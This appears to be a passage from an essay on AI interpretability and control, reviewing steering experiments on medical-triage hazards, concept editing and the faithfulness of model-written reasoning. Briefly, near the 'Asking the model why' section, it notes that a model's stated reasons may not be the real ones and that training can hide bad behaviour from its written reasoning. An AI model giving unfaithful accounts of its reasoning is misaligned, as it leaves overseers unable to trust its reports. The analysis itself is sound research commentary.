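Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability without actionability*, attempted a more ambitious form of control than making a model mention baseball. They tried to correct mistakes that could harm patients. They gave two language models 400 short patient cases, 144 of which physicians had judged hazardous, and counted how often the models' replies called for urgent action. Steerling-8B, the Guide Labs model with a layer of named concepts, did so in 51 of the 144 hazardous cases. Qwen 2.5 7B, an ordinary language model, did so in 65.

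A linear probe on Qwen's activations separated hazardous from harmless cases with a score of 0.982 on the same scale as AxBench's detection scores. The researchers then tried to use the internal information to correct the answers:

| Method | Missed hazards corrected | Correct warnings lost |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B: changing hazard concepts | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 |
| Steerling-8B: changing random concepts | 26 of 85 | 29 of 47 |
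| Qwen: sparse autoencoder features | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
| Qwen: moving layer 22 towards successful cases | 6 of 79 | 6 of 65 |
| Qwen: strong steering vector at layer 23 | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 |

Only the steering vector did more good than harm, and it left three quarters of the missed hazards uncorrected. It would raise the number of hazards Qwen caught from 65 to 80. These counts exclude false alarms among the harmless cases, which pushing the model towards "urgent" might increase.

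The results for Steerling-8B are the most discouraging, because its designers meant people to edit its concepts. Changing random concepts had about the same effect as changing the relevant ones. The 17 corrections came when the hazard concepts were switched off, which should have made the model miss more hazards if those concepts worked as labelled. Apparently the changes only disturbed the model, which sometimes improved its answer by chance.

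The gap between what the probe detects in Qwen and what appears in Qwen's output may be smaller than it looks. Basu and colleagues put it at 53 percentage points by subtracting the share of hazards Qwen caught (45%) from the probe's score (98%), which is a different measure. The way the cases were collected may also have raised the probe's score. Physicians wrote 200 of the cases, 132 of which were hazards, and the other 200 were real patient messages, only 12 of which were hazards. A probe that could only distinguish between these two groups would score 83%.

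The autoencoder's failure is weak evidence against autoencoders in general. Basu and colleagues trained their own on fewer than 63,000 tokens, and about 1,455 of its 16,384 features were active at once, compared with about 10 in the ones that Jørgensen and Hansen used. The study is stronger evidence that finding the right information inside a model is not always enough to correct its answers.

### Models with steps that people can edit

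Kong, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Black Box*, try to make internal concepts more dependable as controls. They ask when the concepts that researchers find in an image model are the ones that shape its images. If a single learned feature mixes "snow" and "mountains", a user can't add snow without also changing the mountains. They want each learned feature to correspond to exactly one true concept, and prove that this is possible under certain conditions, most importantly that each concept depends directly on only a few others. They apply the idea to diffusion models, where early steps settle abstract matters, such as the overall arrangement of a bicycle, and later steps fill in details. They report that the resulting concepts can be used to make fine adjustments. The proof applies only if its conditions hold, and nobody can observe the true concepts behind a photograph to check.

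In *Generative Interpretability via Scalable Neuro-Symbolic Models*, Yang (2026) proposes changing the models themselves. A model would compute its output through several checkpoints that people can read and edit, and everything after a checkpoint would depend on its contents. In Yang's example, a system handles a customer's refund request, and the company can inspect and correct the amount before the system acts. A neural network would compute the value at each checkpoint, and explicit symbols and rules would connect the checkpoints.

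The paper contains no experiments, so there is no evidence yet that such a model would be accurate or easy to correct. Yang concedes that existing systems of this kind are small and specialised, and that nobody knows how to build a set of symbols broad enough for a general language model. Yang also cites Basu and colleagues as having verified that one readable layer is not enough to trace an error to its source. Their experiment instead tested whether editing that layer corrected errors, and only on a single model.

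Even if the design works, it would offer more control than explanation. An employee could change a refund from $500 to $50 but still wouldn't know how the network produced the $500 figure.

### Asking the model why

A user can also ask a language model to explain its answer, and many models write out their reasoning before they answer. These explanations are easy to read, but the model produces them the same way as any other text, and a plausible reason may not be the real one. In the experiment by Lane and colleagues, written rationales from a language model made people follow its recommendations more often without improving their decisions.

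There is more reason to trust reasoning written before an answer than an explanation written afterwards, because the answer can depend on the reasoning. But the reasoning can still leave out something that mattered. Yang says that written reasoning does not faithfully reflect a model's internal computation. The titles of two papers that Yang cites for this make a weaker claim, that models "don't always" say what they think and that their reasoning is "not always" faithful. Even the weaker claim is a problem for users, because a false account may read just like a true one.

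A user can test a model's stated reason by changing the input and running the model again. If the stated reason for recommending a hotel is its price, the user can raise the price and see whether the recommendation changes, running each version a few times because outputs vary. This can show that the stated reason made no difference, but it won't reveal reasons missing from the explanation.

Developers could train a model not to write about bad behaviour, but the behaviour might continue. Controlling a model's explanation therefore makes the explanation less useful as evidence. A user who can make a model give any reason learns little from the reason it gives.

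### Why control does not replace explanation

For many uses of generative models, controlling the output is enough. Someone who wanted a picture of seven cups and got it doesn't need an explanation, and neither does a developer whose software always receives valid JSON.

Control is much less useful when the output has to be true. A hospital could instruct a triage model to call every case urgent. In Basu and colleagues' data, this would catch all 144 hazards and raise 256 false alarms. The hospital would control the output completely but still not know which patients were in danger. Similarly, a report with a wrong figure in it would pass a test of controllability if it had the length and style the user requested.

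Users also need to know what to ask for. If a model's summaries of medical studies leave out side effects, a doctor can request them, but only after noticing they are missing. An explanation can reveal a problem nobody was looking for, as the highlighted snow did for the students who examined the wolf classifier. Developers who learn about the snow can collect better photographs, so an explanation can be useful even if it doesn't give control.

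An output often affects someone other than the person who controls it. Suppose a manager uses a language model to write an employee's performance review. The manager can ask for new versions until one seems right, while the employee sees only the last one and may never learn what the manager requested. Better control helps the manager but could hurt the employee, because the manager can more easily produce a convincing review that supports a decision already made.

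The bank could likewise ask a language model for a polite, clear letter telling Mario that he was refused because of his low savings. The letter could meet every requirement of style and length even if the real reason was his employment record. Where the law entitles people like Mario to reasons, the bank must give the ones that led to the decision, and controlling the letter's wording doesn't establish what those reasons were.

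A person who reviews Mario's case using his faulty employment record may well refuse him again, unless Mario knows to correct it first. For small matters, an organisation may be able to offer a fresh review by a person instead of an explanation, since people affected by a decision arguably need a fair result more.
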